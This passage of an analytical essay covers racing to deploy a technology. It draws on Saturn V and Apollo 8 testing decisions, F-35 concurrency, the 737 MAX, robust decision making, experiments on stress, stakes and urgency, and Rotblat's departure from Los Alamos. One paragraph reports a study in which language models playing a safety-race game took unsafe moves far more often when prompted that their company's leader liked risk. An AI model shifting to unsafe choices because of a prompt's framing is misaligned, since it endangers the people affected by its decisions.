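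Many flaws fall between these extremes, because engineers might notice them in time. With an enmity of 0.2 and a rival due 2 months early, overlap is worthwhile if engineers would have at least a 30% chance of catching the flaw before it did harm. Before choosing overlap, an actor should therefore ask how it would discover a flaw and whether it could still withdraw the product.

### Testing the Moon rocket all at once

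In 1961 President Kennedy promised to land a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. Two years later, NASA still planned to test its Saturn V rocket step by step, flying a working first stage with dummy upper stages and adding a working stage on each later flight. According to NASA's *Stages to Saturn* (2023), reaching a complete vehicle this way would have taken four flights, an extra 12 months and hundreds of millions of dollars.

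George Mueller, who took over the crewed spaceflight programme in September 1963, decided to use all the working stages and a complete spacecraft on the first flight. The Air Force had already used this approach, called "all-up" testing, for missiles. Mueller saw no other way to meet the deadline, and Congress was also pressing for a smaller budget.

The engineers under Wernher von Braun reacted with "shock and incredulity", as one manager put it. Some pointed out that nobody could estimate the chance that a first stage would work on its first flight, and the liquid hydrogen in the second stage was a particular worry. Arthur Rudolph, who managed the Saturn V, used two scale models to show a visiting NASA official how much simpler the Air Force's Minuteman missile was. When he repeated this for Mueller, Mueller replied, "So what?" The old plan also had a serious weakness, because crews would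 have had to rebuild the launch site for each version of the rocket. Von Braun eventually supported Mueller, but asked NASA to keep a fallback plan.

NASA kept its ground tests. Each first-stage engine had to burn for only 150 seconds in flight, but engineers fired it for an average of 650 seconds beforehand. In June 1967 they took the assembled rocket apart after a contractor found weld flaws in another second stage. A practice countdown that should have taken about a week took three. The rocket flew successfully on 9 November 1967, ten months later than Mueller had originally scheduled.

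A failure would have destroyed a rocket and spacecraft worth about $180 million, but nobody was on board. The flaw would have been repairable, since NASA could have found it and tried again. Mueller (1963) also protected the astronauts who would fly later by telling planners, in *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule*, to assume two successful flights before a crewed one. The official schedule allowed for six, with a crew on the third flight only if everything went well.

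### Sending Apollo 8 to the Moon

In the summer of 1968, the lunar module, the craft that would land on the Moon, fell behind schedule and would not be ready until early 1969. George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft, proposed sending the next Saturn V to the Moon without it. The alternatives were to repeat much of the previous mission in Earth orbit or to wait. James Webb, the head of NASA, agreed provisionally in August but put off final approval until Apollo 7 had tested the spacecraft with a crew in October.

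The Space Review's *Artemis 2, Apollo 8, and the problem with history* finds little support in NASA's records for the claim that CIA intelligence led to the Apollo 8 mission. A CIA official made that claim in October 1968, and Frank Borman, who commanded the mission, later wrote that his boss told him the CIA had just learned of a Soviet plan to fly around the Moon before the end of 1968. In April 1968, the CIA had judged a crewed Soviet flight around the Moon unlikely before the second half of the year and more likely in 1969. The Soviet Union's uncrewed Zond 5 circled the Moon in September, after Low had made his proposal. Low's diary attributes the decision to the Apollo schedule, and The Space Review's *The Moon in the crosshairs (part 3)* notes that Borman's boss didn't mention the Russians in his own account.

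The schedule was probably the main reason for the decision. NASA officials knew about the Soviet flights and may have felt some pressure from them, but they were mostly trying to meet Kennedy's deadline. Kennedy had set that deadline because of the Soviet Union, so the race influenced the decision even if no particular Soviet flight did.

General Samuel Phillips, the director of the Apollo programme, recommended on 11 November that Apollo 8 orbit the Moon. Phillips (1968), in *Apollo 8 Mission Selection*, lists arguments for and against the flight. The spacecraft had flown with a crew only once, which might not have revealed every weakness. Once in lunar orbit, the astronauts could return home only if a single engine worked. Most other vital systems had back-ups, but after an emergency near the Moon those would have to last three days. In favour of the flight, Phillips thought that another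 mission in Earth orbit would teach NASA almost nothing new, while a lunar flight would test navigation and communications at the Moon's distance.

The plan committed the crew one step at a time. They would first enter Earth orbit, where they could stay if something was wrong. On the way to the Moon they could turn back early for some faults, and if a check failed on arrival they could loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Their return would depend entirely on the engine only once they entered lunar orbit.

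NASA did relax one check. The second Saturn V flight, in April 1968, fell short of the second success Mueller had called for, with violent oscillations in the first stage and ruptured fuel lines in the upper stages. Engineers corrected both problems and verified the repairs on the ground, and NASA's *50 Years Ago, Apollo 8 is GO for the Moon!* lists certification of these changes among the conditions for approval. But Apollo 8, which carried three people, was the first flight with the repairs.

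The mission succeeded, and the United States landed on the Moon the following July. One success can't show that the risk was acceptable, since an unwise gamble may also succeed. Better evidence that it was acceptable is that NASA named the remaining dangers and kept most of its chances to turn back. Haste could also have lost NASA more time than it saved. After a fire killed three astronauts in a ground test in January 1967, NASA launched no crew for about 20 months, longer than the 12 months that all-up testing was supposed to save.

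### Building F-35s during the tests

The American F-35 fighter shows the drawbacks of overlapping testing and production when flaws are repairable but numerous. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, warned that production would start with almost all of a seven-year flight-test programme still to come. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Not the Right JSF Answer* reported that the auditors wanted slower production so that testing could catch up. The Pentagon disagreed about how far to limit production.

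In 2013 the auditors put the cost of fixing problems found in testing at $1.7 billion over ten years of production, which was small compared with the $57.8 billion the Pentagon planned to spend on 289 aircraft before flight testing of the basic design was complete. When production overlaps with testing, buyers also receive aircraft that can't yet do everything they paid for, and engineers spend time repairing old ones, so people who count only the rework can underestimate the drawbacks.

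The overlap then lasted much longer than planned. The final tests needed a simulator that was years late, and GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2023) found that the programme was building more than 125 aircraft a year before those tests were finished. Each extra year of testing added that many aircraft that might need repairs. Defense News' *One-third of F-35s could be delivered before operational testing is complete* shows the likely extent of the problem. The programme completed the simulator and reached full-rate production in March 2024, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2024).

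The Pentagon repeated the pattern with upgrades. In 2022 the auditors warned that hundreds of aircraft would need expensive new systems that would not be ready until at least 2029 (Defense One, 2022). Testing problems with new computer hardware and software later stopped deliveries for a year. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that deliveries in 2024 were 238 days late on average, although parts shortages also contributed.

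GAO also found that the cost of buying the F-35 had risen by $13.4 billion between 2019 and 2023, but the overlap between testing and production caused at most part of this increase. Slower production also makes each aircraft more expensive and keeps older ones in service longer. The case for overlap would have been stronger if a few months could have decided a contest with a rival. The F-35 program was not in such a contest, so much of the risk it took brought little benefit.

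### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its best-selling airliner. Boeing responded the next year with the 737 MAX, which put larger engines on an old design. Two of the new aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people.

The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) concludes that competition with Airbus put Boeing under great financial pressure to cut costs, keep to its schedule and avoid slowing production. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room. In 2018 a senior manager at the factory, worried about exhausted workers and mounting defects, urged Boeing to stop the production line, but the company kept it running.

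Boeing made some of its most damaging commitments to its customers. It told airlines that pilots of older 737s would not need simulator training for the MAX, and agreed to give Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if Southwest's pilots did need it. These promises gave Boeing a strong reason to play down MCAS, a new system that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and most pilots didn't know the system existed. Boeing assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within about four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

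Boeing could repair the flaw by rewriting the software, and it began doing so after the first crash. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash happened before the new version was ready. American authorities then grounded the MAX for 20 months.

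The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and Boeing and the regulator have suggested that the certification complied with the rules. Unlike the F-35, the MAX had passed its required tests before customers received it, so it is stronger evidence against letting early promises determine what is tested than against overlap. Schedule pressure can also distort judgement, but the discount for Southwest would have given even a calm, rational manager a reason to avoid simulator training.

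### Plans that survive being wrong

An actor that maximises expected value gives each possible future a probability and chooses the plan with the best average result. This works well if the probabilities are good. In a race, they depend on a rival's secrets and on how an untested technology will behave, so they may be little more than guesses.

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND described an alternative, now known as robust decision making, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts start with a proposed plan and simulate it on a computer in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for conditions shared by the futures in which it fails, change the plan to cope with those conditions, and test it again. They often compare plans by regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best available plan for that future. One version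 of the method chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

Consider the earlier example with a third plan, partial overlap. The actor prepares the factory and trains its staff during testing, but builds nothing that the tests might change. This saves 4 months and adds no risk. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the rival's technology is safe, so coming second is worth 0.5. Averaging over the 40% chance of a flaw, and ignoring the cost of repairs, the regrets are:

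| Rival's finish, and the kind of flaw | Careful plan | Partial overlap | Full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months before the careful plan, repairable | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 months before, repairable | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Later, repairable | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 months before, disastrous | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 months before, disastrous | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Later, disastrous | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| **Worst regret** | **0.5** | **0.3** | **0.4** |

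Partial overlap has the smallest worst regret and, if all six futures are equally likely, the best average. But if the actor is 80% sure that the rival will finish 10 months early and 90% sure that any flaw would be repairable, full overlap is worth 0.82 on average and partial overlap only 0.6. If those probabilities are sound, choosing partial overlap to minimise the worst regret gives up a lot of expected value.

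This is the main reason to think the method is too cautious for a race. An actor that insists on a tolerable result in every future may lose to one that bets on the most likely one, and a single far-fetched future can decide the choice because the method ignores how unlikely it is. The objection is partly right, but the method doesn't always favour caution, because losing also causes regret. In the example, full overlap has the smallest worst regret once enmity is above two-thirds. The careful plan does worst in the table because it loses to a rival that a few harmless preparations would have beaten.

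The method is most useful for showing which uncertainty matters. If there is a 10% chance that a flaw would be disastrous rather than repairable, full overlap does better on average than partial overlap as long as the rival has at least a 12.5% chance of finishing 10 months early. That threshold rises to 50% if the chance that a flaw would be disastrous is 50%, and to 80% if a flaw is certain to be disastrous. An actor may therefore learn more by finding out whether it could repair a flaw than by improving its estimate of the rival's date.

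Lempert and Myles Collins compared the approaches in 2007, using the problem of a lake that pollution might suddenly and permanently spoil. They found that robust plans performed slightly worse in the expected case but depended less on the assumptions. They preferred such plans when uncertainty is deep and there are plenty of options. The method will help an actor much less if its only choices are to race or to stop.

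### Sorting commitments

A project usually involves dozens of commitments, and an actor doesn't have to treat them all alike. It can sort them by how hard they are to reverse and how much time they save:

| | Saves a lot of time | Saves little time |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to reverse | Commit now: train staff, prepare sites, order parts that suit any design | Commit if it is cheap |
| Expensive to reverse | Commit in stages, after the tests most likely to change the design | Wait |
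| Impossible to reverse | Finish every test that could reveal a disaster, unless the risk of waiting is clearly greater | Wait |

When an actor can pay to reverse an early commitment, it can divide the expected cost of reversal by the number of months the commitment saves. Suppose there is a 40% chance that tests will change the design. Ordering parts early saves 2 months and scrapping them would cost 2, so the expected cost is 0.4 per month saved. Building the production line early saves 6 months but rebuilding it would cost 30, so the expected cost is 2 per month saved. If saving a month is worth 1 to the actor, it should order the parts early and wait to build the line. Making vaccines before the trials ended was clearly worthwhile by this measure, because a month's delay would have been far worse than wasted doses.

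Saving time on one step helps only if the whole project finishes sooner, so preparing a factory three months early achieves nothing if the project will still be waiting for a licence. Commitments can also become harder to reverse as suppliers hire workers and customers make plans, so an actor should sort them again as the project goes on. Promises belong in the table too, because Boeing's promise about training was easy to make but extremely expensive to withdraw. In AI, a company can usually withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't get every copy back once it has published the model's weights, which are the numbers that make the model work.

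With the four-month test, the laboratory director would finish in month 22, two months after the rival. If ordering parts and training the production staff early would save three months, the director could run the whole test and still finish in month 19.

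## How urgency and high stakes distort judgement

The laboratory director can run the full test and still finish in month 19, but only if someone thinks of ordering parts early. People under pressure sometimes overlook options like that, or cut corners because a rival has. The evidence for this is uneven. Most of the experiments involve students or online volunteers who make decisions in a few minutes, and some well-known ideas about threatened organisations have hardly been tested in experiments.

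### A race between strangers

Fernández Domingos and Han came closest to testing a technological race directly. They paired up strangers online and asked each to run a company racing the other's. In every round, each player chose either a safe move, which took them one step forward, or an unsafe move, which took them one and a half steps and paid more. Each race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20% chance of ending after every round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, but risked losing everything earned in the race. This risk rose in proportion to the winner's share of unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

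Some unsafe play was sensible under these rules. The table gives the points a player could expect, on average, from a race of nine rounds:

| Moves | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| One unsafe move against a rival who is always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Both always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

A single unsafe move was enough to win the whole prize against a rival who always played safe, and it added little risk. But at the two higher risk levels, two players who both kept making unsafe moves did far worse than two who both played safe.

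Before collecting data, the researchers registered their main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice between gambles, to be related to how often they played unsafely. The results, from 338 participants, supported neither prediction. Players chose the unsafe move 55.8% of the time in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group, even though a winner with an average share of unsafe moves had about a one-in-three chance of losing everything in the 60% group and about a one-in-two chance in the 90% group.

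The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. This group chose unsafe moves 64.0% of the time, significantly more than the other groups in a simple comparison. The difference was not significant in an analysis that adjusted for nationality and other characteristics. The adjustment matters because 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

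Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe move if their rival had just done so, if they had fallen behind, or if they had opened the race with an unsafe move. This part of the analysis is exploratory, meaning the researchers chose the questions after seeing the data. Exploratory analysis is good for suggesting ideas, but it produces more false alarms than a test fixed in advance. If researchers look for ten patterns that don't exist, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, they have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

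The effect of the rival's last move is the best supported of the three patterns. After an unsafe move by the rival, the odds of an unsafe reply were about 80% higher, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. But the link was less than half as strong in an analysis that allowed some pairs to be less safe than others, and it then narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The effect of falling behind met that threshold in one version of the main analysis but not in another, and it was clear only when both players had just made safe moves. The effect of the first move missed the threshold once the analysis included what had happened since.

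Every participant faced a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition itself made people act less safely. The risk fell only on the player who took it, whereas a disaster in a real race could harm everyone. Still, if unsafe choices spread from one competitor to another, even a false rumour that a rival has dropped a safety test could do damage.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) later had seven language models play the same game and compared them with the human players over the first five rounds. The models' share of unsafe moves ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, while the human average was 56%. People also varied much more from one another than repeated runs of the same model did. When the researchers sorted the races into 11 common patterns, all 11 appeared among the humans, but 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three.

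Telling a model that the head of its company was very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among the human players, willingness to take risks was almost unrelated to unsafe play.

These results are also exploratory, and the models may not have understood the game. When Pham and colleagues tested one small model's understanding in detail, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. If a government asked a language model to simulate its rival, the answers might therefore reflect the wording of the prompt more than the rival's likely behaviour.

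### Stress and overlooked options

Stress can narrow people's search for options even when they have plenty of time. In 1987 the psychologist Giora Keinan gave 101 undergraduates decision problems on a computer, without a time limit, and put some of them under stress. The stressed students more often chose an answer before they had looked at all the options, and they went through the options less systematically. It made no difference whether they could control the source of the stress. How students searched was also related to whether they answered correctly. If this result holds more widely, giving an anxious team an extra month may not be enough to restore a careful search.

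Evidence from real companies is weaker. Tait (1986), in *Strategic Organizational Decisions and Stress*, surveyed executives at 263 manufacturers that had recently opened or expanded plants, or planned to. The survey tested a theory that people search for information most carefully under moderate stress. Of four measures of careful search, only the number of alternatives considered fitted the theory, and only weakly.

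Stress may also make people slower to notice when the source of danger changes. Neuroscience News' *Stress Diminishes Our Capacity to Sense New Dangers* describes an experiment in which people learned which images came with an electric shock. The next day, the researchers stressed some of them and paired the shocks with images that had been safe. The stressed participants reacted less strongly to the new danger. A racing team might likewise keep watching its rival after its own untested technology has become the greater threat, although learning about shocks differs greatly from planning a research programme.

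Stress may also make people too hopeful. According to a press release from the Association for Psychological Science (2012), a review by Mara Mather and Nichole Lighthall found that stressed people learn more from good outcomes and less from bad ones. They may therefore pay too much attention to the advantages when choosing between options. This would favour a fast plan if people think mainly about winning, but could favour a careful one if they think mainly about a safe launch.

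### Very large rewards

Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues (2009), in *Large stakes and big mistakes*, found that a very large reward can worsen performance, although people usually expect larger rewards to improve it. They paid 87 people in a rural Indian town to play six games that required memory, creativity or physical skill. Each person could earn up to 4, 40 or 400 rupees per game, and 400 rupees was nearly what an average person in rural India spent in a month. People offered the low and middle amounts earned 35% and 37% of the maximum, while those offered the highest amount earned 20%. The drop was statistically clear in three of the games.

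Ariely and colleagues also offered 24 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology up to $30 or up to $300 for two tasks. The larger reward made the students better at pressing two keys in turn as fast as possible, but worse at finding two numbers that added up to 10. It seemed to help with pure effort and interfere with thinking.

A larger experiment gives less reason for concern. In *The roles of selection and practice in mitigating negative responses*, Macera (2025) gave the adding task to 293 students in Chile, for similar amounts of money. The larger reward lowered performance by 6% among the 144 students who did not know the task in advance and had little chance to practise, but this difference could easily have been chance. Students who had signed up specifically for a test of their adding did 12% better for the larger reward, and students who had practised for up to 20 minutes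 did 9% better.

The harm may therefore be greatest when people face an unfamiliar task that they did not choose. A laboratory's engineers are probably less vulnerable, because they chose their work and have practised it for years. The director may be more vulnerable, because nobody gets much practice at deciding whether to launch a technology that could cause a disaster.

Large rewards do little to reduce common errors of reasoning. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases*, gave reasoning problems to 1,236 students in Nairobi, offering some a bonus worth more than a month's income and others a hundredth as much. Students offered the large bonus spent about 40% longer on the problems, but they did significantly better on only one of the six tasks, a test whose questions tempt people to give a quick, wrong answer. On the other five, they made about as many errors as students offered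 the small bonus, with error rates ranging from 40% to 90%. A group of 68 economists and economics students had expected the larger bonus to improve performance by about a quarter.

One of these errors, base-rate neglect, matters particularly when judging a rival. Suppose that one rival in twenty secretly starts a crash programme. A rival with a crash programme has an 80% chance of a sudden drop in its scientists' publications, compared with 20% for a rival without one. A drop then raises the probability of a crash programme from 5% to only about 17%, because most rivals do not have one. People who ignore the base rate may put it near 80%. The results from the students in Nairobi suggest that such people would think for longer if a war depended on the answer, but that many would still get it wrong.

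This is stronger evidence than the Indian experiment because it has far more participants, though they worked alone on short puzzles. Higher stakes may also make some choices less consistent. *How Real is Hypothetical?* (Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues, 2024) studied the Allais paradox, in which people value removing the last bit of risk more than an equal reduction that leaves some risk. Participants' choices departed further from standard decision theory as the stakes rose. Planners might therefore give up too much for a plan that seems to make victory certain.

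### Rivalry, threat and deadlines

Rivalry can make people care more about winning than about the prize. In 2005 Gillian Ku, Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan studied auctions in which people bid more than they had planned. They suggested that rivalry, time pressure and an audience create "competitive arousal", a state in which people want to beat the other bidder almost regardless of cost. Other explanations are hard to rule out in real auctions, since a rival's bid may persuade someone that an item is worth more than they had thought. Sheremeta's contest is better evidence because some players spent money to win it even though the prize was zero.

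Competition also often leads people to take more risks. In the contest experiments that Fernández Domingos and Han review, people tended to gamble more when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took more of the prize. The results varied with the rules and with whether players had won earlier contests. Gambling when behind can be rational, as with the laggards in the earlier models.

In 1981 Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton argued that organisations become rigid when they feel threatened. Leaders make more of the decisions themselves, less information reaches them, and people fall back on methods they know well. This can help against a familiar threat but is dangerous when the threat is new. The theory has been very influential, but the three built it from earlier research on individuals, groups and companies, and no single experiment demonstrates it. Los Alamos did almost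 the opposite in 1944, when it reorganised the whole laboratory within two weeks of giving up on a gun-type plutonium bomb.

Short deadlines can draw people away from more important work. *The Mere Urgency Effect* (Zhu, 2018) acknowledges that people often have good reasons to do urgent tasks first. Urgent tasks may be easier or bring rewards sooner, and people may plan to do the important ones afterwards. Zhu, Yang Yang and Christopher Hsee designed experiments that removed these reasons, and some people still chose the urgent task when another paid more. Medical Xpress (2018) reports that the effect appeared in five experiments and was stronger among people who thought of themselves as busy.

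The experiments used small tasks, such as typing strings of characters backwards. People could do each task only once, and finishing it did not lead to further work (Government Executive, 2018), so only a deadline could have made the worse-paid task more attractive. The experiments can't show how much this tendency to favour tasks with deadlines affects a large project. It might lead a laboratory in a race to prepare for its next demonstration, which has a date, and put off judging whether the race is decisive, which usually has no deadline.

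### RAND in the late 1950s

Daniel Ellsberg's memoirs describe several of these pressures at RAND, where he first worked in the summer of 1958, at the height of fears about a missile gap. He worked 70 hours a week that summer and read secret studies late into the night. Researchers came and went at all hours, and at lunch they talked only about work. Almost every department was working on how to stop a surprise Soviet attack from destroying America's ability to strike back. Ellsberg and his colleague Alain Enthoven, both in their late twenties, didn't join RAND's generous pension scheme because neither expected to live long enough to benefit.

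RAND's analysts were very able and willing to disagree. At one of his first meetings, where his job was to take notes, Ellsberg offered an opinion, and the strategist Herman Kahn told him he was "absolutely wrong". Ellsberg was delighted and felt he had found a home. But even as the analysts argued about how to survive a Soviet missile force, nearly all of them took it for granted that the Soviet Union was building one, which was the group's largest mistake.

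Secrecy and a sense of mission made that assumption harder to challenge. The analysts believed they knew more about the danger than the generals, Congress or even the president, so they had little reason to listen to outsiders who doubted it. They also could not discuss their evidence with most people. At dinner parties the men, who had security clearances, talked about secrets at the table while their wives went into another room. When better estimates of the Soviet force arrived in 1961, Ellsberg realised that they invalidated almost all the secret studies he had read or worked on.

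One man's memoirs can't show that long hours or secrecy caused the mistake. Ellsberg wrote them after decades of campaigning against nuclear weapons, and he may have remembered best what he later regretted. RAND also relied on estimates from government agencies, so calmer people with the same information would probably have been wrong too. Ellsberg changed his mind when the evidence changed, and in October 1961 he helped shape a government speech that let Soviet leaders know the Americans had discovered the truth.

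### When pressure helps

Stress can also improve performance. *Decisions Under Distress* distinguishes two responses to a demanding situation. People who think they can cope enter a "challenge" state and become more eager to act, while people who think they can't cope enter a "threat" state and tend to withdraw. A well-prepared team in a close race may therefore think more clearly than the experiments on frightened students suggest.

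Ordinary incentives usually improve performance. Macera cites a review of 17 studies in which performance pay raised output by 0.36 standard deviations on average, enough to move a median worker to about the 64th percentile. Fear of Soviet missiles also had some good effects. It helped inspire three classic books on arms control in 1961, and people from the Harvard and MIT seminar behind much of this work later contributed to the first nuclear arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, in 1972.

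Alarm is sometimes accurate. The officials who started Operation Warp Speed hurried because people were dying, and they were right to. An urgent response can also be reasonable even if the danger turns out not to exist. Suppose that ignoring a real race would do ten times as much harm as responding to an imaginary one. An actor should then respond whenever the chance that the race is real is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. At 10%, it should respond even though the race will turn out to be imaginary nine times out of ten. The Allies' fear of a German bomb was mistaken, but this alone does not show that their judgement was distorted.

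### How to tell distortion from a sound response

A useful test for distorted judgement is to compare how much an actor's beliefs have changed with how much it has learned. Long hours and raised voices are poor evidence of distortion, since a real emergency also produces them. Moving from 50% to 90% confidence that a race is decisive requires evidence that is nine times as likely to appear if the race is decisive as if it isn't. A director whose confidence has risen this much should be able to name that evidence. If the only changes are a rival's boast and a more anxious mood in the laboratory, 90% is probably too high.

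Judgement is also probably distorted if a plan stays the same when facts that should affect it change, as when players behaved the same way at 60% and 90% risk. Suppose the laboratory director wants to skip the four-month test because the rival will finish in month 20. If new intelligence changes that date to month 30, the director can run the test and still finish eight months ahead. A director who still wants to skip it must have some other reason, such as impatience or a promise to an investor.

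People can also mistake a good reason to act on a possibility for evidence that it is likely. An actor might sensibly start a project because there is a 10% chance of a decisive race, then gradually begin to talk as if the chance were 90%, because the higher number is more convenient for funding, careers and speeches. Under the rule used earlier, the most added risk the actor should accept is 3 points plus 12 times its conviction, so this shift would raise the limit from 4.2 points to 13.8. An actor that was right to start the project could therefore make badly wrong decisions later.

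The list of options is worth checking too. If it contains only "race" and "lose", the planners probably stopped looking too soon. In a real emergency there may be no time to look further, but a race that will last 18 months leaves time to spend an afternoon looking for other options, and they might well find one as simple as ordering parts early.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Recording forecasts and scoring them later has some of the best supporting evidence. Between 2011 and 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran a tournament in which thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for events around the world. A team led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers found that about an hour's training in probability, including how to use base rates, improved accuracy by roughly 10%. The tournament's questions had clear answers within months, but nobody can score the claim that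 a race is decisive in time for the score to be useful.

An actor can instead record smaller forecasts that follow from its view of the race, such as whether the rival will match a new capability by June or build a large new computing centre this year. Even a short record can expose overconfidence. If someone makes ten separate forecasts with 90% confidence and only five come true, the confidence was almost certainly too high. A person whose 90% forecasts were really 90% reliable would get five or fewer right in only about one of every 600 such sets. Writing the numbers down also makes it harder for people to forget that they once had doubts.

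Less evidence supports the premortem, in which team members imagine that their plan has already failed and write down why. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked students to judge a plan for handling a flu epidemic, and found that a premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than other methods, such as listing pros and cons. Lower confidence is useful if people were overconfident, but the experiment did not show that the students then made better decisions.

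If the director of a team in a technological race asks what could go wrong, most people will probably describe losing to the rival, which already worries them. It would be better to ask them to imagine that they won and the technology then failed, or that they finished and discovered that the rival had never been racing.

The record of outside reviewers is mixed. An outside panel in 1959 accepted a forecast of Soviet missiles that was far too high. The analysts who jointly reviewed the suspected launch sites a year later did better, because they could check the evidence as well as the conclusions. Reviewers also need to be free to voice sincere disagreement. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a real dissenter improved a group's thinking more than someone told to play devil's advocate.

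An outside reviewer who feels no pressure may still neglect the base rate. Enke and colleagues found that students made about as many errors with no money at stake as they did for a small bonus. An actor should look for reviewers who are good at judging evidence and have nothing to gain from the answer, and show them the evidence while the plan can still change.

Smaller remedies may help with particular problems. In the *Navigating the Balance Between Urgency and Importance* experiments, people earned points for tasks with different deadlines and values, and those who could plan the order in advance came close to the best possible score. A team in a technological race could set aside time for its most important questions before the week's deadlines fill the calendar. Macera's results suggest that rehearsing difficult decisions might also help, although the practice in that study was 20 minutes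 of adding up numbers, which is very different from rehearsing a decision.

Other remedies may not suit a race. *Reappraisal of Incentives Ameliorates Choking Under Pressure* reports that people did better at a demanding physical task when they thought of a large reward as money they already had and might lose. People who believe a race is decisive probably think about loss too much already. Telling everyone to take more care is also unlikely to be enough, because the students in Nairobi took 40% more time and made nearly the same mistakes.

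The only evidence for separating the people who estimate a threat from those who are funded to counter it is historical. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, gave the highest forecasts of Soviet missiles and was also RAND's main source of funds. Separation removes one obvious motive for exaggeration and has fairly few drawbacks. But it would not have corrected the Allies' mistake about the German bomb, which lasted even though nobody's budget depended on it, and analysts kept too far from the engineers may misunderstand the technology. The laboratory director could get most of the benefit by finding out who produced the 20-month estimate. If it came from an agency that also funds the laboratory, the director should ask for a second estimate from people whose funding doesn't depend on the answer.

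## Setting the conditions for slowing down or stopping

The physicist Joseph Rotblat began working on an atomic bomb in Britain because he feared that Hitler would get one first, and thought the Allies could deter him from using it only if they had their own. He moved to Los Alamos in early 1944 and soon doubted that Germany could be ahead, since the Americans were still far from finishing despite an enormous effort. He kept working in case the Germans had found a shortcut. When he learned late that year that Germany had given up long before, he resigned, and he left for Britain on Christmas Eve.

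Many of Rotblat's colleagues had joined for the same reason, but they stayed. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 essay, he recalls the reasons they gave him. Most often, they were curious whether their calculations were right and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed the project should have stopped but feared leaving would hurt their careers. Rotblat thought these scientists were a minority, and that most were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

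Rotblat was writing 40 years later, and he couldn't ask many questions at the time. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving, so he said he was worried about his wife in Poland. So colleagues who might have agreed with him never heard that someone had left because there was no German bomb.

### Why projects outlive their reasons

In 1985 the psychologists Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people to imagine running a company that had spent $9 million of a $10 million budget on a plane that radar could not detect. A competitor had just started selling a better one, so the company had already lost the race. Even so, 85% said they would spend the last million to finish their own plane. When a different group considered spending $1 million on the same plane, with nothing already spent, only 17% said yes.

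Psychologists call this escalation of commitment, and it seems to be worse when people feel responsible for the original decision. In a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, 240 business students played an executive who divided research money between two parts of a company. Students who had picked one part themselves and then learned that it had done badly gave it an average of $13.1 million of the next $20 million. Those who had inherited the bad choice from someone else gave it $9.4 million.

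Money already spent may not be the main cause. The imaginary plane was also 90% complete, and when Donald Conlon and Howard Garland varied spending and completion separately in 1993, closeness to completion mattered more. Rotblat's account of Los Alamos fits this finding. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he says his colleagues wanted to see whether the theory worked, "having gone so far".

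Most of this evidence comes from students reading short descriptions of imaginary companies, but some comes from real organisations. In a 1997 study, Staw and two colleagues followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that banks were more likely to recognise and write off bad loans after senior managers had left. This suggests that the people who had made the loans were slow to admit that they were bad. New managers also have another reason to write off bad loans, since they can blame their predecessors for the losses.

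Finishing a project can be sensible even when nobody would start it now. Suppose a project costs 100 and people expect it to be worth 150. After they have spent 80, new evidence lowers its value to 30. Finishing costs only another 20, so they should carry on, which leaves them 10 better off than stopping. In late 1944, someone who thought the atomic bomb would shorten the war with Japan could have made this argument without fallacy.

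The argument is much weaker if finishing is dangerous. A 5% chance of a disaster that would cost 400 adds 20 to the expected cost of finishing, so in the example it would be better to stop. As a project goes on, more of the money has already been spent, but most of the danger may still be ahead. Gan's model of an 18-month AI race, for example, assumes that three-quarters of the hazard comes in the last three months. People nearing the end of such a project will feel the strongest pull to finish just as they are about to take the largest risk.

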